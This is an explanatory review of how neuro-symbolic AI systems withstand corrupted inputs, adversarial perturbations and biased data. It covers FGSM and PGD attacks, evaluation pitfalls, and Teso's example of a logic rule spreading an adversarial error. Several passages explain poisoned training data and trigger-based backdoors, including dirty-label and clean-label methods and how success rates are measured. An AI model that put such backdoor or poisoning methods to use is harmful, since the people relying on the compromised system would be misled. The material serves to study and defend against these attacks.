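# Robustness of neuro-symbolic AI systems to perturbed inputs and biased data

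## What neuro-symbolic systems are and how their inputs and data go wrong

A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network with explicit rules. The network turns an image, a recording or a text into symbols such as "digit 3" or "red light", and the rules, which people usually write by hand in some form of logic, determine what follows from those symbols. Researchers have studied such combinations since the 1990s. Van Krieken (2024), in *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems*, writes that the field is motivated by the failings of neural networks, which, among other things, need a great deal of data, provide no reliable explanation of their outputs, and lack robustness when the input varies. Adding rules might improve robustness, because the laws of arithmetic, for example, stay the same when a photograph is blurred. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate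 Backdoor Attacks?*, observe that people often assume neuro-symbolic systems are robust by design, but that few have tested this assumption against an adversary.

The perception network is the neural part of the system, and it maps raw input to probabilities over concepts. Concepts are the symbols that the rules use, each with an intended meaning. The rules may be a logic program, a set of constraints or a knowledge base.

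### The sum of two digits

The standard small example comes from *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019). The input is a pair of images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and the output is the sum of the two digits. A perception network assigns each image ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. A one-line rule then states that if the first image shows N1 and the second shows N2, the sum is N1 + N2. The training data contain only pairs of images and their sums, so the network has to learn to recognize the digits without labels for individual images.

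The rule needs definite digits and the network supplies only probabilities. The system bridges the gap by going through every possible reading of the input. Write $x$ for the input, $z$ for one complete assignment of concepts (here, a pair of digits) and $y$ for the output. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the rules derive } y \text{ from } z],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the rules lead from $z$ to $y$ and 0 if they do not. In words: add up the probabilities of all the readings that would give this answer.

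Take an image of a 0 followed by an image of a 1. In the worked example of Manhaeve and colleagues, the network gives the first image probability 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and gives the second image 0.2 and 0.6. (The rest of the probability lies on larger digits, which cannot add up to 1.) Only two readings give the sum 1, namely 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, so

$$P(\text{sum}=1) = 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.50.$$

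Now suppose the second image is smudged, and the network gives it a probability of 0.2 of being a 0, 0.3 of being a 1 and 0.4 of being a 7. The probability that the sum is 1 falls to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.26, while the reading 0 + 7 alone has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the system answers 7. The arithmetic is correct, and the rule can't detect the error because 7 is a valid sum of two digits.

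Training uses the same formula to adjust the network so that the correct sum becomes more probable. In the unsmudged example, a small increase in the probability of "the first image is a 0" raises $P(\text{sum}=1)$ by 0.6 times that amount, since 0.6 is the probability of the matching 1. The same increase for "the first image is a 1" raises it by only 0.2 times that amount, so training favors the more plausible reading. A network can learn digits from sums alone in this way, but it can also learn a reading that fits the sums and is wrong about the digits, which the literature calls a reasoning shortcut.

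### Where the rules act

In *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*, Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024) review Henry Kautz's division of neuro-symbolic systems into six types and Yu and colleagues' division into three groups, but complain that Kautz's types are so fine that a given system is often hard to place. A coarser division is enough for robustness, based on where the rules act and whether they are still at work when a disturbed input arrives. Most of the evidence concerns four designs.

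**A logic program over predicted concepts.** Manhaeve and colleagues wrote the digit-sum example in DeepProbLog, which extends a probabilistic version of the logic programming language Prolog and computes the sum over readings exactly. The amount of computation grows quickly, since two digits have 100 possible readings and five have 100,000. Scallop, a language built on the database language Datalog (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023, *Scallop*), relaxes the exact computation and can keep only the $k$ most probable derivations of each answer. With $k=1$, the example above would yield 0.48 instead of 0.50, because the reading 1 + 0 drops out. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Cognitive AI Systems*, judge that most neuro-symbolic algorithms are pipelines of this general kind, in which a network feeds a symbolic system. The rules are used for every answer, but they work only with the concepts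 that the network supplies.

**A penalty during training.** Here the rules shape the network while it learns. The semantic loss of Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, measures how far the network's probabilities are from satisfying a constraint $\alpha$:

$$L^s(\alpha, p) \propto -\log \sum_{z \,\models\, \alpha}\; \prod_{i:\, z_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\, z_i = 0} (1 - p_i).$$

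The sum runs over all assignments that satisfy the constraint, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of satisfying it when each concept is drawn at random with the probability the network gives it. The designer multiplies this term by a weight and adds it to the ordinary training loss. Suppose a signal has a red and a green lamp, of which exactly one is lit. If the network gives red 0.9 and green 0.8, the probability of "exactly one" is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 and the loss is about 1.35. If it gives red 0.9 and green 0.1, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. The loss is the same for red 0.1 and green 0.9, because the constraint penalizes contradictions but does not distinguish a correct answer from a consistent wrong one.

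Logic Tensor Networks, which Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, describe in full, pursue a similar aim with fuzzy logic, in which a statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A rule that begins "for all" then needs some way of averaging. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives the usual choice for truth values $u_1, \dots, u_n$:

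$$1-\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(1-u_i)^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With truth values 1, 1 and 0.4, setting $p=1$ yields 0.80 and $p=2$ yields about 0.65, so a larger $p$ makes a single exception count for more. *logLTN* (2023) also applies this design to digit addition, training a digit classifier on the constraint that there exist digits which match the images and add up to the given label. This design differs from the first after training. The semantic loss is no longer used, and although users can still query formulas in Logic Tensor Networks, Wan and colleagues note that the networks still govern inference. Any protection the rules gave must therefore already be in the network's weights.

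**Several detectors combined at inference.** *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (2021) adds weaker auxiliary models to a main classifier and uses domain knowledge to connect their outputs. Slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) illustrate the design with road signs and distinguish two kinds of knowledge. Permissive knowledge runs from a detected attribute to the label. For example, if a detector finds the letters STOP, the sign is a stop sign. Preventive knowledge runs from the label to an attribute. A stop sign must be octagonal, so a round outline counts against that label. (The letters and the octagon are illustrations added here.) The system treats each detector's output as an uncertain variable and picks the label that best fits all of them together. Unlike the digit sum, this design has redundancy,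 so evidence from the other detectors can counter the output of one that is fooled. However, an expert has to write new rules for each application.

In some neuro-symbolic systems, a language model translates a problem from ordinary words into logical formulas, and a solver, a program that carries out deductions mechanically, derives the answer. Given "every train to Leeds stops at York, and this train goes to Leeds", the model should write one general formula and one fact, from which the solver concludes that the train stops at York. Van Krieken counts language models with external tools such as calculators and databases as neuro-symbolic. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) describes a related design, in which a large pretrained model, prompted rather than trained for the task, predicts the symbols that a program takes as input.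 A model that translates for a solver writes the general formulas as well as the facts, so a disturbed input can damage both, and the solver will reason correctly from a mistranslated formula.

### What disturbs the inputs and the data

Disturbances can occur while the system is learning or while it is in use, and they can be accidental or caused by an adversary. Corallo and colleagues stress that the difference between accident and attack matters because an adversary seeks out a model's weak points and noise does not. Success against noise is therefore no evidence of success against attack.

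A corruption is an accidental disturbance of the input, such as blur, fog or sensor noise. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) used two of the standard test sets for corruptions in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*. For digit tasks, they used a version of MNIST with 15 corruptions at a single intensity. For image classification, they used a version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 19 corruptions at five intensities each.

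An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to cause an error. The budget, written $\varepsilon$, limits its size. Most of the experiments use the $L_\infty$ norm, under which the attacker may change every pixel but none by more than $\varepsilon$. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.03 amounts to about 8 of 255 brightness levels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends the budget in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would increase the error, and moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

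$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

A linear toy model shows why such small changes suffice. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, and each weight has size 0.1. If every pixel changes by 0.03 and all the changes push the score in the same direction, it shifts by 784 × 0.03 × 0.1, or about 2.4. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.08. An attacker therefore gets nearly thirty times the effect with changes of the same size, which is why we should treat corruption and attacks separately.

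Real networks are not linear, so the gradient at the starting point soon becomes a poor guide. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size $a$, recomputes the gradient at each, and after each step pulls the image back inside the budget around the original:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + a \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

Here $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the pulling-back step. PGD is normally the stronger test, but its strength depends on the settings. Richards and colleagues allowed 100 steps at a budget of 0.03 for the digit tasks and CIFAR-10, but only 10 steps for a slow task that asks whether a path connects two dots. For photographs of leaves they cut the budget to 0.007, because at 0.03 the attack succeeded every time, which left no differences to compare.

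Poisoned data are training examples that an adversary has tampered with, usually to create a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, appears in the input. Corallo and colleagues model the poisoner as a malicious data supplier who can alter a fraction of the training set (10% by default in their experiments) but cannot change the rules or the training procedure. In a dirty-label attack, the supplier adds the trigger and changes the label to the desired output. In a clean-label attack, the label stays correct, which makes the tampering harder to spot.

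Label noise means labels that are wrong but not maliciously chosen. Manhaeve and colleagues added it to the digit task by replacing some of the sums with random numbers from 0 to 18, and had the program learn the share of noisy labels along with the digits. In a neuro-symbolic system, a wrong label harms the network indirectly. If the images of a 0 and a 1 carry the label 5, training pushes the network towards 0 + 5, 1 + 4, 2 + 3 and their reversals, each of which gives the wrong digit for at least one image.

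In skewed data, some classes, groups or combinations are rare, missing or tied to irrelevant features. A system's rules can produce skew even when the underlying concepts are evenly distributed. If all digits are equally common, 10 out of 100 pairs add up to 9, but only one adds up to 18. With five digits, a sum of 0 occurs once in 100,000 cases. A network that learns sums directly therefore has almost no examples of the extremes, while one that learns digits and uses a rule to add them gets equally many examples of each digit. The rule can't correct skew in the concepts themselves, because it can't supply examples of digits missing from the data.

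Distribution shift is the broadest term, covering any difference between the training data and the data a system receives in use. Examples are road signs from a new country, and fog when all the training pictures were taken on clear days.

### How to measure robustness, and how to mismeasure it

The plainest measure is accuracy on disturbed inputs. Many studies prefer relative accuracy loss, which expresses the damage as a share of what the model could do to begin with:

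$$\frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under disturbance}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

Richards and colleagues call this quantity adversarial success (ASR) for attacks and corruption success rate for corruptions. Corallo and colleagues use the same abbreviation for a different measure, the attack success rate of a backdoor. They consider the test inputs that the model gets right without the trigger and whose correct output is not already the attacker's target, and measure the share that the trigger turns into the target. A backdoor also has to leave clean accuracy intact, or the victim would notice it, so this rate should be reported with a score on clean inputs.

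Relative accuracy loss can mislead because it divides the drop in accuracy by clean accuracy, which can favor a model that had little accuracy to lose. Models A and B, the first two in the table below, are invented examples. Model B has the smaller relative loss, but model A is still the better choice for use under attack.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under disturbance | Relative accuracy loss |
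|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model A | 90% | 60% | 33% |
| Invented model B | 60% | 45% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, network alone | 77.2% | 62.1% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-10, with rules ($k=1$) | 71.5% | 58.2% | 18.6% |

The last two rows show the same thing in practice, using corruption results from Richards and colleagues. They compared a plain classifier with a Scallop system that predicts 11 concepts, such as "has wheels", and looks up the class in a knowledge base. (The accuracies under corruption are computed here from their other two figures.) The Scallop system's relative loss is one percentage point smaller than the plain classifier's, but its accuracy is about four points lower.

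An attack can also be too strong to be useful for comparing models. Under PGD, the same CIFAR-10 systems lost between 94% and 97% of their accuracy. Richards and colleagues write that the network alone kept the higher accuracy under attack, but their figures work out to about 2.2% for the network and 1.9% to 4.1% for the four versions with rules. These are all below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes, so ranking them means very little.

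Average accuracy can also hide problems. For skewed data, Richards and colleagues report the gap in accuracy between users from well-represented and poorly represented groups, which can stay wide while overall accuracy improves. Output accuracy can also hide errors in the concepts. For example, when adding a 0 and a 1, a network that mistakes each digit for the other still gets the sum right.

All of these figures come from testing particular disturbances. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) treats robustness as a formal property that must hold for every input close to a given one, and most of those inputs appear in no data set. Establishing this property requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the allowed limit changes the output. A failed attack is not enough, because a better attack might succeed.

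Testing whether the rules help requires a neural baseline that otherwise differs as little as possible from the neuro-symbolic system. The two should share the same encoder, the layers that turn raw input into internal features. Corallo and colleagues gave both of their models the same encoder, data and optimisation, and varied only the last stage, which was a learned classification layer in one and a logic program in the other. Earlier work by Li, Huang and Naik did not match the models this closely. They report that their Scallop system learned a small maze game in 50 episodes and then succeeded 99.4% of the time, while a purely neural player reached 84.9% after 50,000. But the Scallop system's network classified one cell of the grid at a time, while the neural player received the whole image. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of dividing up the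 image, and it measures learning speed rather than robustness. Even a matched encoder does not guarantee a fair comparison. When Richards and colleagues tested models on adding five digits, the baseline reached only 28.3% on clean images, against 96% or more with rules, so it had not learned to add even before its performance collapsed under attack.

The attack must also suit the system being tested. Suppose an attacker targets only the digit network and tries to make it misread as many digits as possible. The attack might make the network read 0 and 1 as 1 and 0, which leaves the sum unchanged, and the experimenter would credit the rules with robustness when the attack was simply badly aimed. An attack on the whole system follows the gradient of the loss on the sum back through the rule to the pixels, so it makes only changes that move the final answer. Richards and colleagues attacked in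 this way, with full access to the symbolic part. This is easy with DeepProbLog and Scallop, because their training already needs those gradients. An ordinary solver provides no gradient, so a failed gradient attack on a system that uses one may not be evidence of robustness. Where several detectors vote, an attacker who knows the rules will target the combination of detectors that decides the label, and a test that perturbs only the main classifier will make the system look safer than it is.

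## Three views on whether symbolic rules make a system robust

Researchers disagree about whether symbolic rules make a system robust. Some say they do, because a law of arithmetic or logic holds whatever the input looks like. Others say the perception network is the weak part of the system, and that rules don't strengthen it and can carry an error from one concept to another. The rest think protection depends on the design, the task and the attacker's goal, so they expect no general answer.

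### The case that rules protect

In *The Next Decade in AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2020) calls an AI system robust if people can depend on it to apply its knowledge consistently across many kinds of problem and to carry what it learned in one setting over to another. This definition includes accuracy on perturbed inputs but is broader. His examples include an image classifier that recognizes school buses but fails on one tipped over on a snowy road, and a reading system that names the right quarterback until somebody adds an irrelevant sentence about a different one. Marcus also quotes mistakes by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which put the number of frogs on a log at seventeen after two of six had left and three had joined. Language models have long since stopped making that kind of mistake, but his main argument does not depend on it.

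It rests on a much smaller task, copying a string of binary digits. Suppose a network is trained on the strings 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, each paired with itself as the correct output. People infer at once that the output equals the input. A multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, also learns the four examples and copies new strings such as 1110 correctly, but given 1111 it typically returns 1110. Because all the training strings end in 0, the last output unit has learned to always produce 0. Marcus traces the result to his own work of 1998, in which extra hidden layers made no difference. He grants that success depends heavily on how the designer sets up the problem. A network that used the same weights for every position would pass this test, but its designer would have already built in most of the rule.

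A programmer avoids the difficulty by writing f(x) = x. The computer can bind the variable x to any string, and the operation treats all strings alike. Marcus writes that such operations work "independently of experience". He concludes that a robust system needs variables and operations over them, and that it must combine these with deep learning or something like it, since they contribute nothing to learning by themselves.

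d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, reach a similar conclusion from three common criticisms of deep learning: that it is brittle under adversarial attack, that nobody can explain its outputs, and that it needs too much data and energy. Between them, the two papers supply most of the reasons for expecting rules to protect.

Rules can exclude impossible outputs. Suppose two images each show a digit from 1 to 4, and the system knows that the digits add up to 5. Only four of the 16 possible pairs satisfy the rule, so an attacker cannot make the system give 12 of the 15 wrong answers, however badly the network reads the images. This holds only if the system enforces the rule when it produces an answer. A penalty applied only during training makes violations less likely but still possible.

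A system also can't mislearn a rule that somebody has written down. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb point out that to learn a statement about all x, a system would in theory have to see every x. In practice it has to generalize from the examples it has, and it may do so wrongly, as the perceptron did with the last digit. In logic, one can state the generalization directly. They argue that if a network turns out to be adding two handwritten digits, people would probably prefer a precise calculation that extends to any value, which symbols easily provide.

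The same reasoning applies to poisoned data. Müller, Vogt and colleagues (2022), in *Security of AI-Systems*, a study that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published, note that a method which does not learn from data is not susceptible to data poisoning. No quantity of doctored training pictures will turn a handwritten 2 + 2 = 4 into 2 + 2 = 5. (The pictures can still corrupt the network that reads the 2s.)

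Another reason to expect rules to improve robustness is that the network does not have to learn from examples what the rules already supply, and a learned system is least reliable where it has seen few examples. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb illustrate this with the concept of an ancestor. A system that has the definition can follow a family line of any length, including lengths absent from its data, whereas listing every possible chain of relations in advance would be impractical. They also write that researchers have expected symbolic constraints to help neural networks handle data unlike their training data, but they offer no measurement of this effect.

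Finally, people can inspect the rules and the steps that lead to an answer. According to d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, a knowledge base provides a trace, or proof history, showing why the system reached a particular decision. In the earlier example of a network that read a smudged 1 as a 7, the trace would be 0 + 7 = 7, and anyone who looked at the two images could see which one had been misread. They could not see this if the network output only the sum. Guo, Li and colleagues have built an auditing framework on this advantage, with verification, traceability and correction as its three parts.

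Inspection may help with bias too. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb report that many companies reacted to the European Union's data protection regulation by deleting variables such as gender and race from their systems. Other variables act as proxies for the deleted ones, so the deletion may only hide a bias that people could have found by extracting rules from the trained network. They insist that anyone who extracts rules should measure fidelity, meaning how accurately the rules reproduce the network's behaviour, because an explanation with low fidelity may look excellent and not describe the network at all. They concede that a large knowledge base, taken as a whole, may be no easier to understand than a large network.

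These are good reasons to trust the reasoning step, but they give little reason to trust what comes before it. In Marcus's copying task, the inputs are already symbols. If a network had to read the four binary digits from a smudged photograph, the rule f(x) = x would copy any digit the network misread. Similarly, the trace shows that the system used a 7, but not why the network read the input as a 7.

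There is also little evidence from large systems. Vanderbilt University's project page *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)* describes advantages in safety and verifiability as expected for engineered systems but not yet shown in "convincing, scaled examples". Wan and colleagues list robustness among the benefits of combining neural, symbolic and probabilistic methods, and attribute better handling of uncertainty to the probabilistic part. But they call integrating the three in a principled way a fundamental and open challenge.

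Müller and colleagues make the most careful attempt to extend the optimism about hybrid systems from natural disturbances to deliberate attacks. They write that people who work on safety have long assumed hybrid systems can help overcome the drawbacks of purely statistical ones, especially under distribution shift. Natural and deliberate disturbances both confront a system with something its training did not prepare it for, so there is some reason to think that a method that copes better with natural ones will also be harder to attack. Müller and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, describe the security of hybrid systems as "largely unexplored", and warn that a robustness test cannot replace a security check.

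### The case that the weakness stays in perception

In *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, Teso (2020) writes that adding symbolic knowledge, when done right, can improve accuracy, reduce the need for data, make a model easier to interpret and prevent invalid outputs. But he argues that it can also "propagate the negative effects of adversarial examples", and shows how with the two digits that add up to 5.

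The first image shows a 1 and the second a 4. In the digit-sum task described earlier, the system had to work out the sum. Here it knows the sum and has to work out the digits. The network reads each image separately, and its probabilities for the digits 1, 2, 3 and 4 are

$$p_1 = (0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0,\ 0), \qquad p_2 = (0.2497,\ 0.2497,\ 0.2497,\ 0.251).$$

The system assigns a high probability to its answer for the first digit but is very uncertain about the second, where the correct digit, 4, is only slightly ahead. Without the rule, it picks the most probable digit for each image and answers (1,4), with probability 0.9 × 0.251 ≈ 0.226.

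With the rule, the system sets the probability of every pair that does not add up to 5 to zero, and rescales the others so that they sum to 1:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \text{rule}) = \frac{p_1(x_1)\,p_2(x_2)}{Z} \quad \text{if } x_1 + x_2 = 5,$$

where $Z$ is the total probability of the valid pairs before rescaling. The pairs (3,2) and (4,1) drop out because the network has ruled out a 3 or a 4 in the first image. That leaves (1,4) with 0.2259 and (2,3) with 0.0250, so $Z$ is about 0.251 and (1,4) ends up with a probability of about 0.90. So far the rule has helped a great deal. It has used a clear first digit to settle an unclear second one.

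Now an attacker perturbs the first image so that the network's probabilities for a 1 and a 2 are swapped, giving $p_1 = (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0)$. The second image is unchanged. Without the rule, the system answers (2,4), which has one digit wrong. The rule forbids this answer because 2 + 4 is 6. Before rescaling, the valid pairs (1,4) and (2,3) have probabilities 0.1 × 0.251 = 0.0251 and 0.9 × 0.2497 = 0.2247. After rescaling, (2,3) has a probability of about 0.90, so the system with the rule gets both digits wrong.

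| System | Answer before the attack | Answer after the attack | Wrong digits after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | (1,4), probability 0.226 | (2,4), probability 0.226 | 1 |
| With the rule | (1,4), probability about 0.90 | (2,3), probability about 0.90 | 2 |

The rule is true, since the images do show two digits that add up to 5. It does harm because the system has to make its readings consistent with the rule, and the smallest change is to drop the low-confidence reading, which was correct, and keep the high-confidence one, which was wrong. Correcting the rule therefore wouldn't fix the problem, and neither would adding probabilities, which the system already used.

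In this example, enforcing the rule also makes the attack harder to notice. The answer (2,4) contradicts a known fact, so a system that only checked the rule would flag it. A system that enforces the rule replaces it with an answer that satisfies the rule, and its confidence is about 0.90 both before and after the attack. A trace would contain 2 + 3 = 5, which looks correct unless someone checks the images.

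How much does this depend on the nearly useless second reading? A little extra arithmetic, which is not in Teso's paper, gives the condition. With only two pairs left, the odds of the correct pair against the false one are

$$\frac{P(1,4)}{P(2,3)} = \frac{p_1(1)}{p_1(2)} \times \frac{p_2(4)}{p_2(3)}.$$

The attack has made the first ratio 1 to 9, so the rule corrects the error whenever the second image favors a 4 over a 3 by more than 9 to 1. Suppose the second image is clear, and the network gives the 4 a probability of 0.97 and each other digit 0.01. The odds are then 97/9, or about 11 to 1, in favor of (1,4), so the system gets both digits right. The same rule that spread the error in Teso's version removes it here. However, if an attacker can push the false reading of the first image to 0.99 against 0.01, the odds become 97/99, and the system narrowly favors (2,3) again.

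The rule favors whichever reading has higher confidence, so it may protect better against accidental damage than against attacks. Blur or dirt often lowers a network's confidence, which lets the undamaged readings override the damaged one. An adversarial perturbation can produce a false reading with high confidence, which may then override the correct readings.

Teso argues that, depending on the rules, fooling one network may disturb any subset of the outputs, so hardening a single network is not enough when a system contains several. Hardening all of them may not be enough either, because if one still fails, even by chance, the effects spread. He concludes that defenders have to make the whole system robust, including the probabilities in its symbolic part. He adds that an attacker who knows the rules might use them to design minimal attacks on a chosen output. In his example, an attacker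 who wanted the system to misread the second digit, but had access only to the first image, could do so through the rule.

This is a thought experiment. Teso trained no network and perturbed no image, and he chose the probabilities to make the effect visible. The example proves that a true rule can make things worse, but it doesn't show how often that happens in a system with realistic readings.

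### More parts, more ways in

A second argument against assuming that rules protect a system comes from computer security. An attack surface is the set of points at which an adversary can interfere with a system. A neuro-symbolic system has more of these points than a neural network because it has more parts, which have to pass information to one another. Corallo and colleagues write that the interface between the neural and symbolic parts gives an attacker an additional target. They also summarize Parmar, who argues that neuro-symbolic systems are not inherently safe and divides their attack surface into five layers: neural perception, symbolic knowledge, reasoning, orchestration and data.

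These invented examples illustrate the layers. At the perception layer, an attacker might alter the pixels of a road sign. At the symbolic knowledge layer, an attack might delete the fact that ambulances have priority. At the reasoning layer, someone might submit a problem so complex that the solver runs out of time and the system falls back on a default answer. In the orchestration layer, the code that passes results between the parts, a fault might attach the concept "red" to the wrong traffic light. At the data layer, a malicious supplier might poison the training set.

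Agiollo and Omicini (2023), in *Measuring Trustworthiness in Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, observe that most work on these systems tries to demonstrate predictive performance or reasoning ability, and little of it addresses trustworthiness. They call for dedicated measures of trustworthiness, including robustness. Corallo and colleagues interpret this to mean that an evaluation should examine how the neural and symbolic parts are coupled. Testing the parts separately would miss Teso's effect, because in his example the rule is true, the misreading is an ordinary adversarial error, and the second wrong digit appears only when the network and the rule work together.

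Still, a longer list of entry points does not show that a system is easier to break. A purely neural model also has a perception layer and a data layer, and the rules may block attacks that come through these. The symbolic part adds knowledge, reasoning and orchestration, which an attacker usually can't reach by altering a picture. Müller and colleagues distinguish between cybersecurity and AI security. In cybersecurity, an intruder gets past a computer's access controls and then steals or changes its models, data or software, and the main remedy is better access control. In AI security, the attacker tailors an input or a training example to the weaknesses of a particular method. Deleting a fact from a knowledge base is normally a cybersecurity attack, and an intruder with that much access could also replace the neural network.

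The distinction weakens when a language model writes the rules from the user's text. The input then determines the symbolic knowledge, so an attacker may be able to change the rules without breaking into the system. The attack-surface argument therefore applies more strongly to systems that translate text for a solver than to a digit adder with one fixed rule.

### The case that it depends

Corallo and colleagues hold that robustness depends on how strict the rules are and whether they are compatible with the attacker's goal. Both other camps can accept their premise that an attacker who can alter only images or training data can influence the answer only through the concepts. The rules then determine which answers those concepts can produce. If no false concept leads to the attacker's target, the attack fails even when the network is completely fooled. Otherwise, the rules do not prevent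 the attack.

In the digit-sum task, for example, suppose the images show a 0 and a 1, the attacker can change only the first, and the network reads the second correctly. The sum then lies between 1 and 10, whatever the first image becomes. An attacker who wants the answer 15 can't get it, but one who wants any wrong answer has nine to choose from. If the attacker can change both images, every sum from 0 to 18 is possible and the rule excludes nothing. The same network and rule can therefore give complete protection, very little or none, depending on what the attacker wants and which inputs the attacker controls.

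Robustness depends on a system's design as well as its task. The digit adder, for example, has no second detector to correct a false reading. Corallo and colleagues mention two systems, one for recognizing traffic signs and one for detecting events in data streams, whose designers built the logic and training specifically to defend against adversarial perturbations. They accept these systems as evidence that knowledge about a task can support robustness, but argue that a purpose-built defence cannot establish that ordinary neuro-symbolic systems are robust by design.

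The position that "it depends" is compatible with every possible result unless its holders can say in advance which systems will resist which attacks. Corallo and colleagues try to do so with a quantity they call reachability, the largest share of inputs that one fixed false concept could send to a given output under the rules. If a trigger always makes the first digit read as 9, for example, an attacker who wants the sum 15 needs a 6 in the second image. With evenly distributed digits, that occurs once in ten cases, so the attack can succeed on at most about 10% of inputs. Anyone who knows the rules can calculate this limit before training a model, so test results could refute the position.

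This view also has some early support. In their backdoor experiments, Corallo and colleagues found that the logic program was more robust than its neural baseline on average, but its advantage varied greatly with the attacker's target. The Scallop comparison by Richards and colleagues also gave mixed results, since the ranking on CIFAR-10 depended on the measure.

However, reachability describes what the rules permit, not how easily an attacker can fool the network, so a high value is only a warning. It also assumes that the rules are correct and that part of the input is trustworthy. It treats an output as dangerous only if the attacker has chosen it, which leaves out attackers who only want the system to fail.

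### The questions on which the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether errors in perception reach the answer. Everybody accepts that some do and some don't, depending largely on the form of the rule. Addition passes on any error in a single digit, because changing one digit always changes the sum. Another rule might require a car to stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the crossing. When both conditions hold, the network can miss either one and the car still stops, but when only one holds, missing it can cause an accident. How often errors get through therefore has to be measured, separately for noise and attacks.

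A deeper dispute concerns whether concepts mean what the rules assume. The argument that rules protect a system depends on "digit 3" standing for the digit 3. Reasoning shortcuts break that assumption, and training with fewer labels, which looked like an advantage, leaves room for them. Corallo and colleagues suggest that an attacker could in theory exploit these shortcuts to corrupt the concepts while keeping every output consistent with the rules. Inspecting the system's reasoning would then be much less useful, because a trace would contain the words "red light" while the network was responding to something else in the picture.

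Rules can offset skewed data for rare sums of common digits, as the digit adder showed, but not for rare digits. Similarly, a lender may apply the same rule to everyone and still treat some groups unfairly if the network that supplies the concept "stable income" recognizes it less reliably in those groups.

The camps divide differently over changes in the environment. Müller and colleagues give as examples day turning to night, summer turning to winter, and a move from Europe to Asia. A rule about red lights still holds after dark, which is Marcus's point, but the network may need new training to detect the lights. A move to another country can change the traffic rules themselves. Someone who notices can edit a written rule in minutes, but if nobody notices, a fixed rule will stay the same. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb would like systems to use nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new evidence can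 overturn an earlier conclusion. It is an empirical question whether existing systems adapt well enough and whether the rules speed up or slow down their adaptation.

The rules themselves may also be wrong. Marcus claims that a properly implemented operation works for all inputs of its class, "ignoring bugs, errors in a programmer's logic, etc", but those are hard to ignore in practice. According to an interview in Syracuse University's *Trusting AI to Do the Hard Stuff* (2025), rule-based systems can follow rules perfectly, but it is often difficult to obtain the rules from data. Exceptions are a particular problem. Müller and colleagues give penguins and flying fish as awkward cases for a child who is learning what birds and fish are. A system with the rule that everything that flies is a bird would get flying fish wrong every time, even without an attacker. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb note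 that exceptions may matter for robustness even when they are too rare to matter statistically.

People can check a small set of rules by logic, but the perception network is much harder to analyse, and a proof about the rules alone would not have prevented the failure in Teso's example. Teso suggests borrowing from sensitivity analysis, which studies how much a probabilistic model's answers change when its numbers change. Designers could add constraints that keep the probabilities of competing answers far apart, so that a small shift in one reading would not change which answer is more probable. He expects this to be computationally demanding for complex models. Corallo and colleagues also point to a formal method by Manginas and colleagues for verifying probabilistic neuro-symbolic systems against perturbations of limited size. Such a method has to cover the network and the rules together,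 because the attacker changes the network's input but the wrong answer comes from the rules.

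## How much accuracy is lost when test inputs are disturbed

The fullest set of figures comes from a 2025 comparison by Richards and colleagues. For each of six tasks, they built a Scallop system and a neural baseline with the same encoder, then disturbed the test inputs. Scallop's rules helped a great deal in the two tasks that involved adding or counting over several images, but in three of the other four, the Scallop system was easier to attack than the baseline.

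### The tasks and the models

Two of the tasks take two, three or five MNIST images as input. One is to add the digits, and the other is to count the images that show a 3 or a 4. A small convolutional network turns each image into features. In the baseline, two further layers learn to map those features to the answer, while in the Scallop version a program computes the answer from them.

On CIFAR-10, the program looks up the class from the 11 concepts described earlier. For photographs of leaves, the network predicts the shape, margin (edge) and texture, and the program uses them to choose among 11 classes. For spoken words, the network predicts up to six phonemes (speech sounds), and the program matches them to one of 13 words. The last task, Pathfinder, is to decide whether a path connects two dots.

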